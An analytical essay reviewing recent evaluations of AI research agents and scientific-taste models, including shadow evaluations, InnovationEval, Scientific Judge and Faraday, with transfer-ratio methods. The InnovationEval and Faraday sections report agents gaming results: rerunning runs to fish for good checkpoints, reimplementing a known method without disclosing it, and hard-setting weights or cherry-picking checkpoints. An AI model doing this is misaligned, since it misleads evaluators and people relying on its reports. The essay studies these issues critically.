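A problem can date from after the cutoff even when everything needed to solve it was already common in the field, as *AInstein* illustrates. Mishra and colleagues had a model rewrite the abstracts of 1,214 ICLR 2025 papers as problem statements that left out the solution. Other models then proposed solutions from memory alone, without search or experiments. They succeeded on over 70% of the problems but matched the published method less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues see this as a sign of problem-solving, because a model that recalled the paper would have given the paper's answer.

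The low match rate is good evidence that the models were not recalling those particular papers. It's weaker evidence against recall in general, since a solution that doesn't match the paper's may still be a standard technique from another one. The models did well where the methods were familiar and failed where the solution required an analogy from another field, as we would expect if they were mostly choosing from a large stock of known techniques.

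A model judge decided whether each proposal was feasible and solved the problem, and nobody ran the proposals. Twenty researchers also did a blind comparison of the models' solutions with the published ones on a smaller set of ICLR 2026 problems. Excluding ties, they judged the models' solution more likely to solve the problem 73.5% of the time. But people may overrate a model's idea until someone tries it, as in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

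### Shadow evaluations

A stronger test is to give an agent a question whose answer nobody has published and have it do the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* did this with what it calls shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agent can use the open web because the authors' findings are not there.

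The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its usual inputs. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, and additional GPU credit. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the tabular paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

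The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem on their own. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The trouble began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

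This fits the distinction between patterns and methods fairly well. Published papers show plausible first hypotheses better than any other part of research, but they rarely show failed attempts or how researchers decided whether to repair an experiment or abandon it. This is only an interpretation, and members of the study's team disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or premature commitment to one idea.

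The team also repeated the tabular experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. It otherwise failed in much the same ways, but it also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, which left little for scaling up its best idea or writing the paper. So the result does not seem to be specific to one model or one piece of software.

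Two questions are a very small sample, and both are from machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher on a different approach. In their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and say they would like future core teams to include people who disagree with them. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may have encouraged the overconfident negative result.

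The study also had no comparison group. No human team worked on the same questions in six days with the same resources, and the agents did not attempt comparable questions from before their cutoff. The scores therefore show that the papers were bad, but not how much worse the agents did because the questions were new.

### InnovationEval

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI had two agents try to invent a new technique for post-training language models that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch judged the agents by a measured result rather than a reviewer's opinion. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and their models had not been trained on the SDPO paper. Each agent could use 3,000 hours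 of GPU time.

The main score is the share of SDPO's improvement that an agent achieves:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from rerunning nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% when counting only the legitimate part and comparing at similar training times. Even that part seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. It also reran its experiments, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned this only in passing in its write-up.

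Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished the study, and Owen and Bye tested two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The test was no longer a fair temporal split for these models, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Its transcript shows that it searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result.

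Astra's score shows how contamination can be mistaken for discovery. The newer model may have become much better at inventing methods, and anyone who saw only the score and the write-up might conclude that it had, but this test can't show it.

InnovationEval covers only one target method, SDPO, and it is a demanding one. Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, while many human teams try to improve post-training and produce nothing worth publishing. An agent that falls well short of SDPO might still do as well as a typical team with the same resources. No human team worked under the same conditions, so the study does not show whether this is the case.

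Shadow evaluations are easier to renew because there are always more unpublished papers. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat theirs regularly, and the study's team has named GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as models to test on a larger set of papers. However, each question is useful for only a short time. The persona paper is already public, so it could be in the training data of newer models.

### Why failure doesn't prove earlier recall

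The new tasks differ from those in older benchmarks in much more than date. They last days instead of hours, the goal is less clear, and the standard is a successful paper by specialists. An agent with a good method could fail for any of these reasons, so the contrast between these results and the high scores on older benchmarks doesn't show that the older successes were recall.

Failure on a problem from after the training cutoff can be weak evidence that an agent's earlier successes came from recall, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose those successes are equally likely to have come from recall or from a method, and the agent then fails a six-day research project. An agent that relied on recall would fail 90% of the time, but the project is so hard that one with a method would fail 80% of the time. The failure then raises the probability of recall only from 50% to 53%. If the new problem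 were no harder than the old ones, and an agent with a method would fail only 30% of the time, the same failure would raise it to 75%.

In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still did not match the paper's result. Its difficulty was therefore not only that it didn't know the answer, but also that the method was complicated to get working, which an agent would have to do whether or not the idea came from memory.

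Success on a new problem is more informative than failure, because an agent cannot recall an answer that did not exist when it was trained. Models have had such successes. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected public data on discoveries. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results has accelerated somewhat, while optimisation shows no dramatic change. Models may still have used familiar techniques to make these discoveries, and a list of successes omits failed attempts.

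To find out how much recall contributed, an evaluator would need to give the same agent old and new questions of similar difficulty, with the same budget and kind of grader. Shadow evaluations could do this by adding questions from papers published before the model's cutoff and blocking web access for both sets. If an agent regularly scored 5 out of 6 on the old questions and 1 or 2 on the new ones, recall would become the most likely explanation. If it scored 1 or 2 on both, the problem would be weak research ability in general.

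## Training in one field and testing in another

In a field-transfer test, the evaluator trains a system only on one field, such as computer science, and then tests it in another, such as physics. Testing on research that appears after a model's cutoff usually doesn't do this, because that research still belongs to a field the system trained on.

The score in field B means little by itself, because some fields are easier than others. The evaluator also needs the model's score in field B before training, and the score of a second copy trained on all fields, including B. Together they give a transfer ratio:

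transfer ratio = (score after training on A only − score before training) / (score after training on all fields − score before training)

All of these scores come from tests in field B. Suppose a model scores 50% in physics before training, 56% after training on computer science alone and 62% after training on all fields. The ratio is 6/12, or 50%, so training on computer science produced half the improvement that training on all fields did. A ratio of 0 means that training on A did not change the score in B, and a negative ratio means that it made the model worse at B. When all-field training barely helps, the ratio is unreliable because the denominator is close to zero.

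Evaluators often leave out a second model trained in the test field. For example, Faraday's test on science papers didn't include an agent trained on science papers, so Faraday's gain can't be expressed as a fraction of the gain from training in that field.

### Learning to predict citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they call Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact.

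The training data consisted of 720,341 pairs of preprints posted by the end of 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, because citation habits vary between subfields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualified, but one with 100 and 80 did not.

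The model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing, and picks a paper. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In one case, it correctly picked a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, reasoning that optimisation algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change frequently.

The main test has 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, from papers not used in training. Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a commercial model without this training, scored 81.6%. With only 1,000 pairs, the 1.1-point difference is too small to show which model is better.

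### An answer has to survive a swap

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore show the model every pair in both orders, and count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper both times. A model that guesses independently each time scores 25% (½ × ½), and one that always picks the first paper scores 0%. A model with a consistent but irrelevant rule, such as preferring the longer title, would score about 50%.

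Some of the gain from training may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement, especially in weak models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in the study, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. It could have reached about 50% just by learning to give the same answer in both orders, which would account for up to 45 of the 57 points it gained.

The same problem can affect stronger models. Suppose a model is right in both orders on 60% of pairs and contradicts itself on the other 40%. If training only makes it pick one paper at random from each of those contradictory pairs and keep that choice in both orders, its score rises to 80%. This is an extreme case, but a score that combines accuracy and consistency can't rule it out. It would help to know how often each model was wrong in both orders and how often it contradicted itself.

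### How much carried over from computer science

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained a second set of judges on only the 75,530 computer-science pairs. After this training, Qwen3-30B scored 83.3% in mathematics, slightly more than its 82.7% in computer science. That looks like perfect transfer until we notice that it already scored 79.9% in mathematics before any training. The gains, in percentage points, tell a different story:

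| Model and test field | Gain from computer science only | Gain from all fields | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 3.4 | 9.8 | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B, physics | 6.5 | 16.8 | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B, other fields | 7.2 | 13.5 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 13.7 | 13.2 | 104% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, physics | 18.8 | 19.1 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, other fields | 18.7 | 18.3 | 102% |

For Qwen3-30B, well under half of the gain carried over to mathematics and physics. For Qwen2.5-32B, an older model of similar size, training on computer science alone worked as well as training on everything.

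The ratios for individual fields are rough. The percentages imply that the test had 204 mathematics pairs, so the 35% is a net gain of 7 correct pairs divided by a net gain of 20. A net gain of 7 could be chance if training changed the result on even a dozen or so pairs, some for better and some for worse. Pooling the three unseen fields gives a steadier figure of about 42% for Qwen3-30B.

The contrast between the two models is probably not due to chance, though. Pooled in the same way, the ratio is 46% for the smaller Qwen3-4B and between 79% and 101% for the other six models (five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model).

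### Why the ratios might differ

The all-field judges had over nine times as much training data as the computer-science judges, and 83% of the all-field data was physics. A low ratio could mean that training on computer science helps little with judging physics, or that the computer-science judges' 75,530 training pairs were too few.

The computer science scores help to separate these explanations. In that field, Qwen3-30B gained 9.3 points from the smaller training set and 10.1 from the full one, so the smaller set produced nearly all of the gain. If the shorter training were the whole problem, we would expect a larger shortfall in computer science too. Qwen3-30B probably missed things specific to mathematics and physics. Training another judge on 75,530 pairs drawn from all the fields would test this properly.

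Model size may also matter. Among the three largest Qwen2.5 models, the pooled ratio rises with size from 79% to 93% to 101%. Qwen3-30B looks like an exception, but it may be closer to a small model because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Perhaps larger models learn more general reasons why a paper attracts citations, while smaller ones learn which topics are popular.

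The smallest Qwen2.5 models don't fit that pattern, since their transfer ratios are also high. After training on computer science, Qwen2.5-1.5B had transfer ratios of 86% in physics and 81% in the other fields. Its scores there were 52.4% and 51.4%, barely better than those of a guesser that gives the same answer in both orders. Such consistency could explain the high ratios, since it applies equally well to every field.

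The unseen fields also differ in how unfamiliar they are. The "other" group includes statistics and electrical engineering, and one of its categories is machine learning as statisticians practise it. That may be why Qwen3-30B's ratio was highest in that group.

### Later papers, other measures and matched pairs

Tong and colleagues also tested the all-field judges on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all later than the training papers. Qwen3-30B improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. The two Qwen3 models each gained about 12 points on the 194 pairs that appeared after both models were released, so recall of those papers cannot explain the gain.

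Two further tests measured success by something other than citations. In the first, Qwen3-30B had to pick the ICLR submission with the higher review scores from each of 611 pairs, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. But these pairs matched some of the best-reviewed submissions with some of the worst, typically about 6 points apart on a 10-point scale, and choosing between two decent papers would be much harder. In the second, which used 599 pairs labelled by online attention, such as news coverage and social media, the same model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3%.

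A judge might also do well by recognising the work of famous groups or fashionable topics. To check this, the team matched 541 pairs so that both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and three-month period. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were very similar in meaning. The two Qwen3 judges still gained between 8.3 and 11.8 points. This is good evidence against the simplest shortcuts, although two papers on similar topics can still differ in how fashionable they are.

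The judges did less well on 160 pairs of biology preprints from a different server. Training raised Qwen3-30B by 5.6 points and Qwen3-4B by 3.1, or only nine and five more pairs judged correctly. Nobody trained a judge on these biology papers, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. Biology wasn't entirely new to the judges, because the training data included some quantitative biology, with categories for genomics and neuroscience.

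### From judging ideas to proposing them

Scientific Thinker is a model that proposes ideas. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Tong and colleagues trained it against a small version of Scientific Judge, in a tournament:

reward = number of ideas beaten / (number of ideas in the group − 1)

The model writes several ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7. Training used 4,000 papers from January to July 2025.

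Three commercial and open models voted on whether the trained or the untrained model had the better idea. The larger Thinker won 81.5% of the time on 200 new papers from the same months and 83.0% on 200 papers from August to December. Training also raised its average win rate against the three voting models' own ideas from 30.3% to 54.2%.

A control experiment suggests that most of this improvement came from optimising against a judge, whether or not that judge was trained on citations. When an ordinary language model served as the judge during training, the Thinker still won 73.0% of comparisons on papers from the same months and 70.5% on the later ones, where equally good ideas would win about 50%. The citation-trained judge did produce better results than the ordinary model.

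The voting models also received the same instructions as the training judge, to pick the paper with more citations. Their majority vote is right 84.4% of the time on real papers, but an invented abstract has no citation count to check the vote against, and nobody carried out the ideas. Scientific Thinker was also not tested in a field left out of its training, so the transfer ratios above apply only to judging.

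### Journal tiers in the social sciences

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals instead of citations. They object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are not available when reviewers decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Experts sorted the journals of eight fields into four tiers. A language model then reduced each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words, without the results or the names of the authors and journal. The task is to predict the tier from the pitch, and random guessing scores 25%.

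The best model fine-tuned on each field's own journals scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best fine-tuned model scored 59.2%, while 11 leading commercial and open models averaged 31.1%. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties.

Little of this carried over to other fields. Gong and colleagues tested the models trained on management in the other seven fields, where Qwen3-30B scored 5.7 points higher on average than its untrained version. Training it on each field's own journals raised its score by 37.4 points, so the transfer ratio is about 15%. The ratios for Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-nano are about 22% and 21%. The amount of data does not explain the small gains well, because the management set was larger than the field's own set in five of the seven fields.

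The average combines very different results. In political science, Qwen3-30B gained 16.5 points from management training, nearly half of what it gained from political science training. In psychology, it scored 30.0% after management training, slightly worse than before training, compared with 85.5% after psychology training.

The list of psychology journals suggests a reason. The lowest tier includes specialised journals on religion, ecopsychology and infant psychology, the next tier up includes one on ageing, and the second-highest includes one on environmental psychology. A model could score well by learning which topics go with which tier, which would be useless in another field. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues don't explain the results, because untrained models score near chance. But an untrained model has no information about how these particular experts ranked the journals,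 and fine-tuning could supply it.

Changing the dates of the training articles hurt performance much less than changing their field. Qwen3-30B scored 22.5% on the management test before training, 46.7% after training on articles from 2015–2020 and 58.3% after training on recent ones. By the same calculation as before, training on the older articles produced about 68% of the gain from training on recent ones.

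We can't compare the 15% directly with the ratios for Scientific Judge, because the denominator here is training on the test field alone, not on all fields. The tasks also differ, since a citation judge only has to rank two papers from the same field, but a model that assigns tiers has to apply the right boundaries between tiers for each field. In all seven new fields, the management models chose "strong" too often and "limited" too rarely, so they may have ranked the pitches better than their scores suggest.

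Gong and colleagues conclude that larger models transfer better, because GPT-4.1 had the highest average score in the new fields, 37.9%. This agrees with the pattern in Qwen2.5, but it is weak evidence because they don't report GPT-4.1's scores in those fields before training. Part of its lead may predate training.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is more optimistic that fields share standards, because it found that models trained on one field's expert ratings were only slightly better than a single model trained on every field. However, the single model had been trained on ratings from all the fields, so its success shows that one model can learn several sets of standards, not that it can apply them to a field it has never seen.

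### What citation prediction leaves untested

Scientific Judge chooses between finished papers, whose abstracts usually include the main result. A system that designs research has to choose before there are any results. It also has to decide what to measure, what to compare it with and what to do if the first idea fails, none of which is needed to choose correctly between two abstracts.

Citations are also a poor guide to whether a study is sound. In the invented dementia example, one plan compares people who take the blood-pressure drug with everyone else, and another compares them with people starting a different drug. The first comparison is weaker, but it could easily produce a more striking result and more citations. A judge that predicted this correctly would have good scientific taste by Tong and colleagues' definition, but rewarding a planner for high scores from that judge could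 make its plans worse.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the specially trained models agreed with scientists about which of two ideas was more feasible only 62% of the time in both biology and social science. Guessing would give 50%.

Researchers also disagree about what is worth doing. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals, so a judge that always gives the same answer cannot agree with all of them. The team adapted several judges to predict the preferences of seven quantum-algorithm researchers, using 15 choices from each person. Starting from Scientific Judge led to a score of 0.644, compared with 0.583 for a general-purpose judge and 0.693 for the team's own system. These gaps are uncertain because there were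 only ten test choices per researcher.

To measure how well research design transfers, an evaluator would have to apply the ratio to the plans themselves. The evaluator would train one planner only on machine-learning goals and another on medical goals as well, then have epidemiologists grade both planners' plans for medical studies without knowing which planner wrote each one. Goel and colleagues tested how plan-writing transfers between medicine and machine learning, but used language models as graders.

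## Holding out a kind of research method

A system can move to a new field and still do the same kind of study. One of the science papers used to test Faraday trains a model to predict the energy of molecules, then compares its errors with those of standard chemistry approximations. This is an ordinary machine-learning study applied to molecules. A system trained only on image-classifier research would need new data and some new vocabulary to replicate it, but would already have learned the steps.

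The method can also change while the field stays the same:

| | Machine learning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Train a model with and without a new component | Randomly assign patients to one of two drugs |
| Observational study | Compare published models to see whether those trained on cleaner data do better | Compare past patients who happened to receive each drug |

For a system post-trained only on controlled experiments in machine learning, the randomised trial differs from the training tasks only in its field, the comparison of published models differs only in its kind of method, and the study of past patients differs in both.

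Many scientific benchmarks include little variety in research methods because of how their makers choose papers. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) narrowed 497 benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025 to ten, to get tasks in which a coding agent can raise a fixed score using a single graphics chip. Lu and colleagues explain that Scientist World leaves out theory papers and papers that mainly report a finding. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is broader, building on 15 papers from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Some of its tasks have no score to raise, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. But every follow-up study has to be possible in code alone, which rules out laboratory work, fieldwork and interviews.

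### Leave-one-method-out testing

A direct test would work like cross-validation, with kinds of method as the folds:

1. Label each study by its design, such as controlled experiment, simulation, observational study, proof, or qualitative work like interviews.
2. Set aside some studies of every kind for testing, keeping each paper's tasks together.
3. Train a system on the remaining studies of every kind except one, and test it on the kind it missed.
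4. Go back to the original model and repeat with a different kind left out.

The transfer ratio from the field tests also works here. It would be the gain from training on every kind of research method except the one being tested, divided by the gain from training on all kinds.

Leaving out one kind of study also shrinks the training set, which could lower the score by itself. The evaluator could control for this by training the comparison system on the same number of studies. With 1,000 training studies of each of five kinds, each leave-one-out system would train on the 4,000 studies of the other four kinds, and the comparison system would train on 800 of each of the five kinds, for the same total.

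No published study appears to have tested a research system on a held-out kind of research method. Goel and colleagues, for example, divided their research goals into machine learning, medicine and a mixed group of eight quantitative subjects, rather than by study design.

Researchers have run similar tests on agents in games and simulated environments. *LatentGym* (2026) used four games, including hangman. For each game it held out, it trained a model on the other three in a new run of about 650 steps, then tested the model on the held-out game. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Scores usually improved less in the other environments than in the training one, and sometimes they fell. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 18 points on a simulated shopping site after it was trained to answer questions by searching.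 Its score on the same site fell from 28.6 to 10.3 when it was trained instead to follow instructions in a simple grid world.

The effect of training on an unfamiliar task can depend heavily on what the training contained. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, which uses four environments including a simulated science laboratory, attributes most of this variation to how much information the training environment presents and how much planning it requires. If the same is true of training on research, an average over all the held-out methods could hide large differences between them, so evaluators should report the result for each method separately.

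### Sorting studies by design

Studies are hard to label correctly by research method. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, even trained methodologists agree poorly when they classify studies, including on whether a study is experimental or observational. When studies that use the held-out method are mislabelled, they stay in the training set. If observational research is held out and labellers mistake 10% of 1,000 observational studies for experiments, the system will still train on 100 observational studies.

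An automatic classifier could help, because it can estimate a probability for each label. *A similarity metric, rubric, and unified hierarchy for biomedical publication types* uses a model that estimates the probability that an article belongs to each of 72 types. An evaluator could remove from the training set every study with more than a 10% chance of being observational, and test only on studies with at least a 90% chance. This would leave the studies in between unused, and fields outside biomedicine would need a new classifier.

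The same work measures how similar the types are and groups the close ones, which would help decide how much to leave out. A cohort study follows people forward from an exposure, such as taking a drug, while a case-control study starts with people who have a disease and looks back. Leaving out cohort studies would be a weak test if the system still practised case-control studies, because many of the same problems arise in both.

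Holding out a method is also harder when studies combine several. A paper might simulate an epidemic and then check the simulation against hospital records. *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms* gave each study one primary design label and, where necessary, up to three secondary ones. With labels like these, an evaluator could exclude from training every study that has the held-out method as a primary or secondary label, and test only on studies that have it as their primary label. If the method is as common as simulation, this might remove a large part of the training set.

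Some designs are also much rarer than others. *The FAIR database*, a search tool for public-health research, had 489,295 randomised trials to train its classifier on, but trial protocols make up less than 0.01% of the articles in its source. A rare design may provide too few test studies for a useful margin of error.

### Difficulty, cost and earlier reading

Some kinds of study are harder to plan or grade than others. The transfer ratio accounts for this, as it does for differences between fields, because all of its scores come from the same test studies.

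The results can be misleading if the grader is poor at assessing one of the methods. A model judge that is poor at assessing interview research might reward a plan for including baselines and ablations, and the system would seem to have generalised when it had only reused practices from its training. Specialists in each method would have to grade at least a sample of the plans.

The five-method design above needs six training runs, one with each method held out and one for comparison. At Faraday's scale, those runs would total more than 300,000 attempts. Using written plans would take far fewer resources, since nobody has to carry them out, and a small open model would be enough for a first test.

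The underlying language model's pretraining data already describes every method in the list, and this problem is harder to avoid. A high transfer ratio would show that training on other kinds of study made the model better at applying a method already described in that data, but not that it could work out an unfamiliar one. Testing that would require removing descriptions of, say, observational research from the pretraining data, which would be very expensive and would probably miss some.

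The test would still be worth running, partly because post-training could make a model worse at other kinds of research. After thousands of machine learning exercises, a model that could previously plan an observational study might no longer check which patients the hospital records include, and might add random seeds instead. This would show up as a negative transfer ratio.

### How Faraday learned to replicate papers

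Faraday provides the closest evidence from a research system. It is Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, post-trained on a set of tasks called Replica. Falck and colleagues trained it on machine-learning papers and tested it on papers that apply AI to chemistry, materials, weather and biology.

In each task, the agent must redo the experiments behind one blacked-out figure within an hour, and write them up. Gemini 2.5 Pro found and removed the figures, and the team then inspected every task by hand. If the original experiment is too big to run in that time on the available seventh of a GPU, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

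Faraday plans the work and interprets the results, but it is instructed not to write code. Instead, it calls Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a tool. Codex ran on the small GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and on GPT-5.5 in the later stages and in the evaluation. The evaluation compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with Codex alone, also running on GPT-5.5. The comparison with Codex therefore measures what Faraday, a much smaller model, adds by directing it.

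The reward came from a model judge. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without seeing the original figure. The judge, which was again Codex with GPT-5.5, then had ten minutes to inspect the agent's files, rerun its code if necessary and compare its figure with the real one. It gave a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions, and the reward was their average:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
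- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- whether it followed the rules and did not cheat

Faraday had no access to the rubrics. In the later stages, the judge scored each attempt three times to reduce noise and estimated how much each step contributed to the result. It tended to give more credit to decisions made early or midway through an attempt, and to steps that delegated work to the coding tool.

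One training task came from a 2002 paper on neural networks that learn precise timing. When the network failed to learn, the coding tool tried to set its weights by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network properly. Codex, working alone on the same task, steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a point in training that showed the expected result.

### What the 73% and the 60% measure

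Faraday outperformed both Claude and Codex on 73% of the tasks that Falck and colleagues call in-distribution, and on 60% of the science tasks. These figures are not enough to show that the change of field caused the 13-point difference.

The in-distribution tasks are the 242 training tasks. By the end of training, Faraday had attempted each of them about 218 times and received a reward each time, so it may have learned what works for those particular figures. The other systems had no such practice. The fall from 73% to 60% therefore reflects both the loss of this practice and the change of field, and separating the two effects would require testing Faraday on machine-learning papers it had never seen.

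Falck and colleagues estimate that papers from three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year. If Faraday beat both rivals on about 73% of these tasks, the change of field would be the likely cause of the fall in its score. If it beat them on only about 60%, practice probably inflated the original 73%, and the change of field had little effect.

The fall may also be partly due to chance. Adjusted as before for several tasks coming from the same paper, the 95% interval for the change between the two sets runs from a rise of 3 or 4 points to a fall of almost 30. Differences in difficulty matter less here than they would for raw scores, because all three agents attempted the same tasks.

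The 60% win rate is still a good result. Three equal agents would each win a third of the tasks, and even the bottom of the 60% figure's interval, about 45%, is above that. But the wins were often modest. On the science tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's.

The untrained Qwen model also had the coding tool, Codex, and worked in the same way as Faraday, but it was the weakest agent in the comparison. It directed Codex so badly that the pair did worse than Codex alone. After training, the pair did better on both the science and machine-learning papers. This is good evidence that Faraday learned something that applies beyond the papers it practised on.

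Falck and colleagues go further and argue that Faraday must have learned a transferable approach to replication and not "a specialised procedure", because the test covers research areas it never trained on. That would follow if the test papers needed a different procedure from the training papers, but most don't. For example, one paper's figures show that a weather model beats the official forecast, and another's show that a new way of describing crystals predicts their properties as accurately as existing ones. In both cases the researchers trained a model on existing data and compared its errors with those of other methods.

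A machine-learning habit can fit these papers well. In one of the science tasks, the figure shows that more training data improves a model that predicts the forces between atoms. Faraday repeated the training five times at each data size and reported the spread, while Codex's best attempt trained once at each size. Repetition is the right check here because a small difference could be due to chance in training. In the dementia example, repeating the analysis with five random seeds would not help explain why doctors prescribed the drug to some patients and not others.

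### Was Faraday just more thorough?

Falck and colleagues examined the tasks on which Faraday had the largest lead and concluded that it behaved more like a rigorous scientist. In their examples, it implemented the mechanism the paper was about, while its rivals used a shortcut or hard-coded the answer.

These are the most favourable cases, however. Averaged over all the training tasks, Faraday did better than its rivals on the depth of its experiments, reproducing the claim and matching the figure, but was only about level with Claude on faithfulness to the paper's method and scientific integrity.

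An experiment with prompts supports the same conclusion. It tested whether better instructions could close the gap. In each of 24 rounds, Codex attempted ten training tasks eight times each, and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's instructions using the results and the judge's comments. The final instructions contain plenty of sensible advice, such as to train the real model and to average at least three runs. Opus also wrote in them that agents keep ignoring the rule about time and submit their work with more than 40 of the 60 minutes unused. Codex did not do meaningfully better with these instructions than with the original ones.

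Part of Faraday's advantage may therefore come from persistence. The agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a lack of persistence is a weakness of current agents, and fixing it would help in almost any field. But a system can be persistent without knowing how to choose a research method.

Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting does not seem able to match post-training. The comparison was uneven, because the prompt search used 1,920 attempts, while Faraday's training used nearly 53,000. The published comparison also averages over all the tasks, including the 78% that Faraday had trained on.

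### Altered papers, bigger experiments and a better tool

In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote ten papers, five from the training set and five from the test set, into two tasks each, so that the published figure was no longer the right target. One task kept the claim but used a different dataset, and the other kept the setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. For instance, the original paper on Adam, a popular optimiser, shows that training can become unstable without a certain correction step. One variant makes the same claim for training on images of clothing instead of handwritten digits, and the other claims that the step is unnecessary.

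Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of the 20 tasks. Claude did not take part, which left only two agents. If they were equally good, each would be expected to win half the tasks, and a result this lopsided would almost never happen by chance. Counting by paper instead of by task makes little difference, since Faraday won both tasks for nine papers and one of the two for the tenth.

It's less clear what the reversed claims measure. If the correction step does matter, an honest experiment will contradict the rewritten paper. The rubrics give agents credit both for reproducing the claim and for openly reporting a failure to reproduce it, and the score doesn't show which Faraday did better. Falck and colleagues warn that they never validated the judge on invented papers. Changing the dataset or reversing the claim also leaves the kind of study the same.

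The team also tested Faraday and Claude with much more computing power. They used eight papers outside the training set, and each agent had one attempt at a full-size replication of each, with up to eight hours and eight GPUs. Faraday had a higher average score and did better on five of the eight papers. If the agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five 36% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that its skills carry over to larger experiments. The judge had also not been validated at this scale.

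Faraday also worked with a coding tool it had not trained with. A version trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as its coder scored higher on the science tasks when it used GPT-5.5 instead, though a better coder would probably help most agents. Training without any coding tool gave worse results and collapsed after about 300 steps.

### What the experts thought

All of these scores depend on the rubric judge, so Falck and colleagues compared it with people who had doctorates or were working towards them. In one study, 19 of these experts ranked attempts at ten tasks, chosen because the rubric judge disagreed on them with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task. When the two judges ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109).

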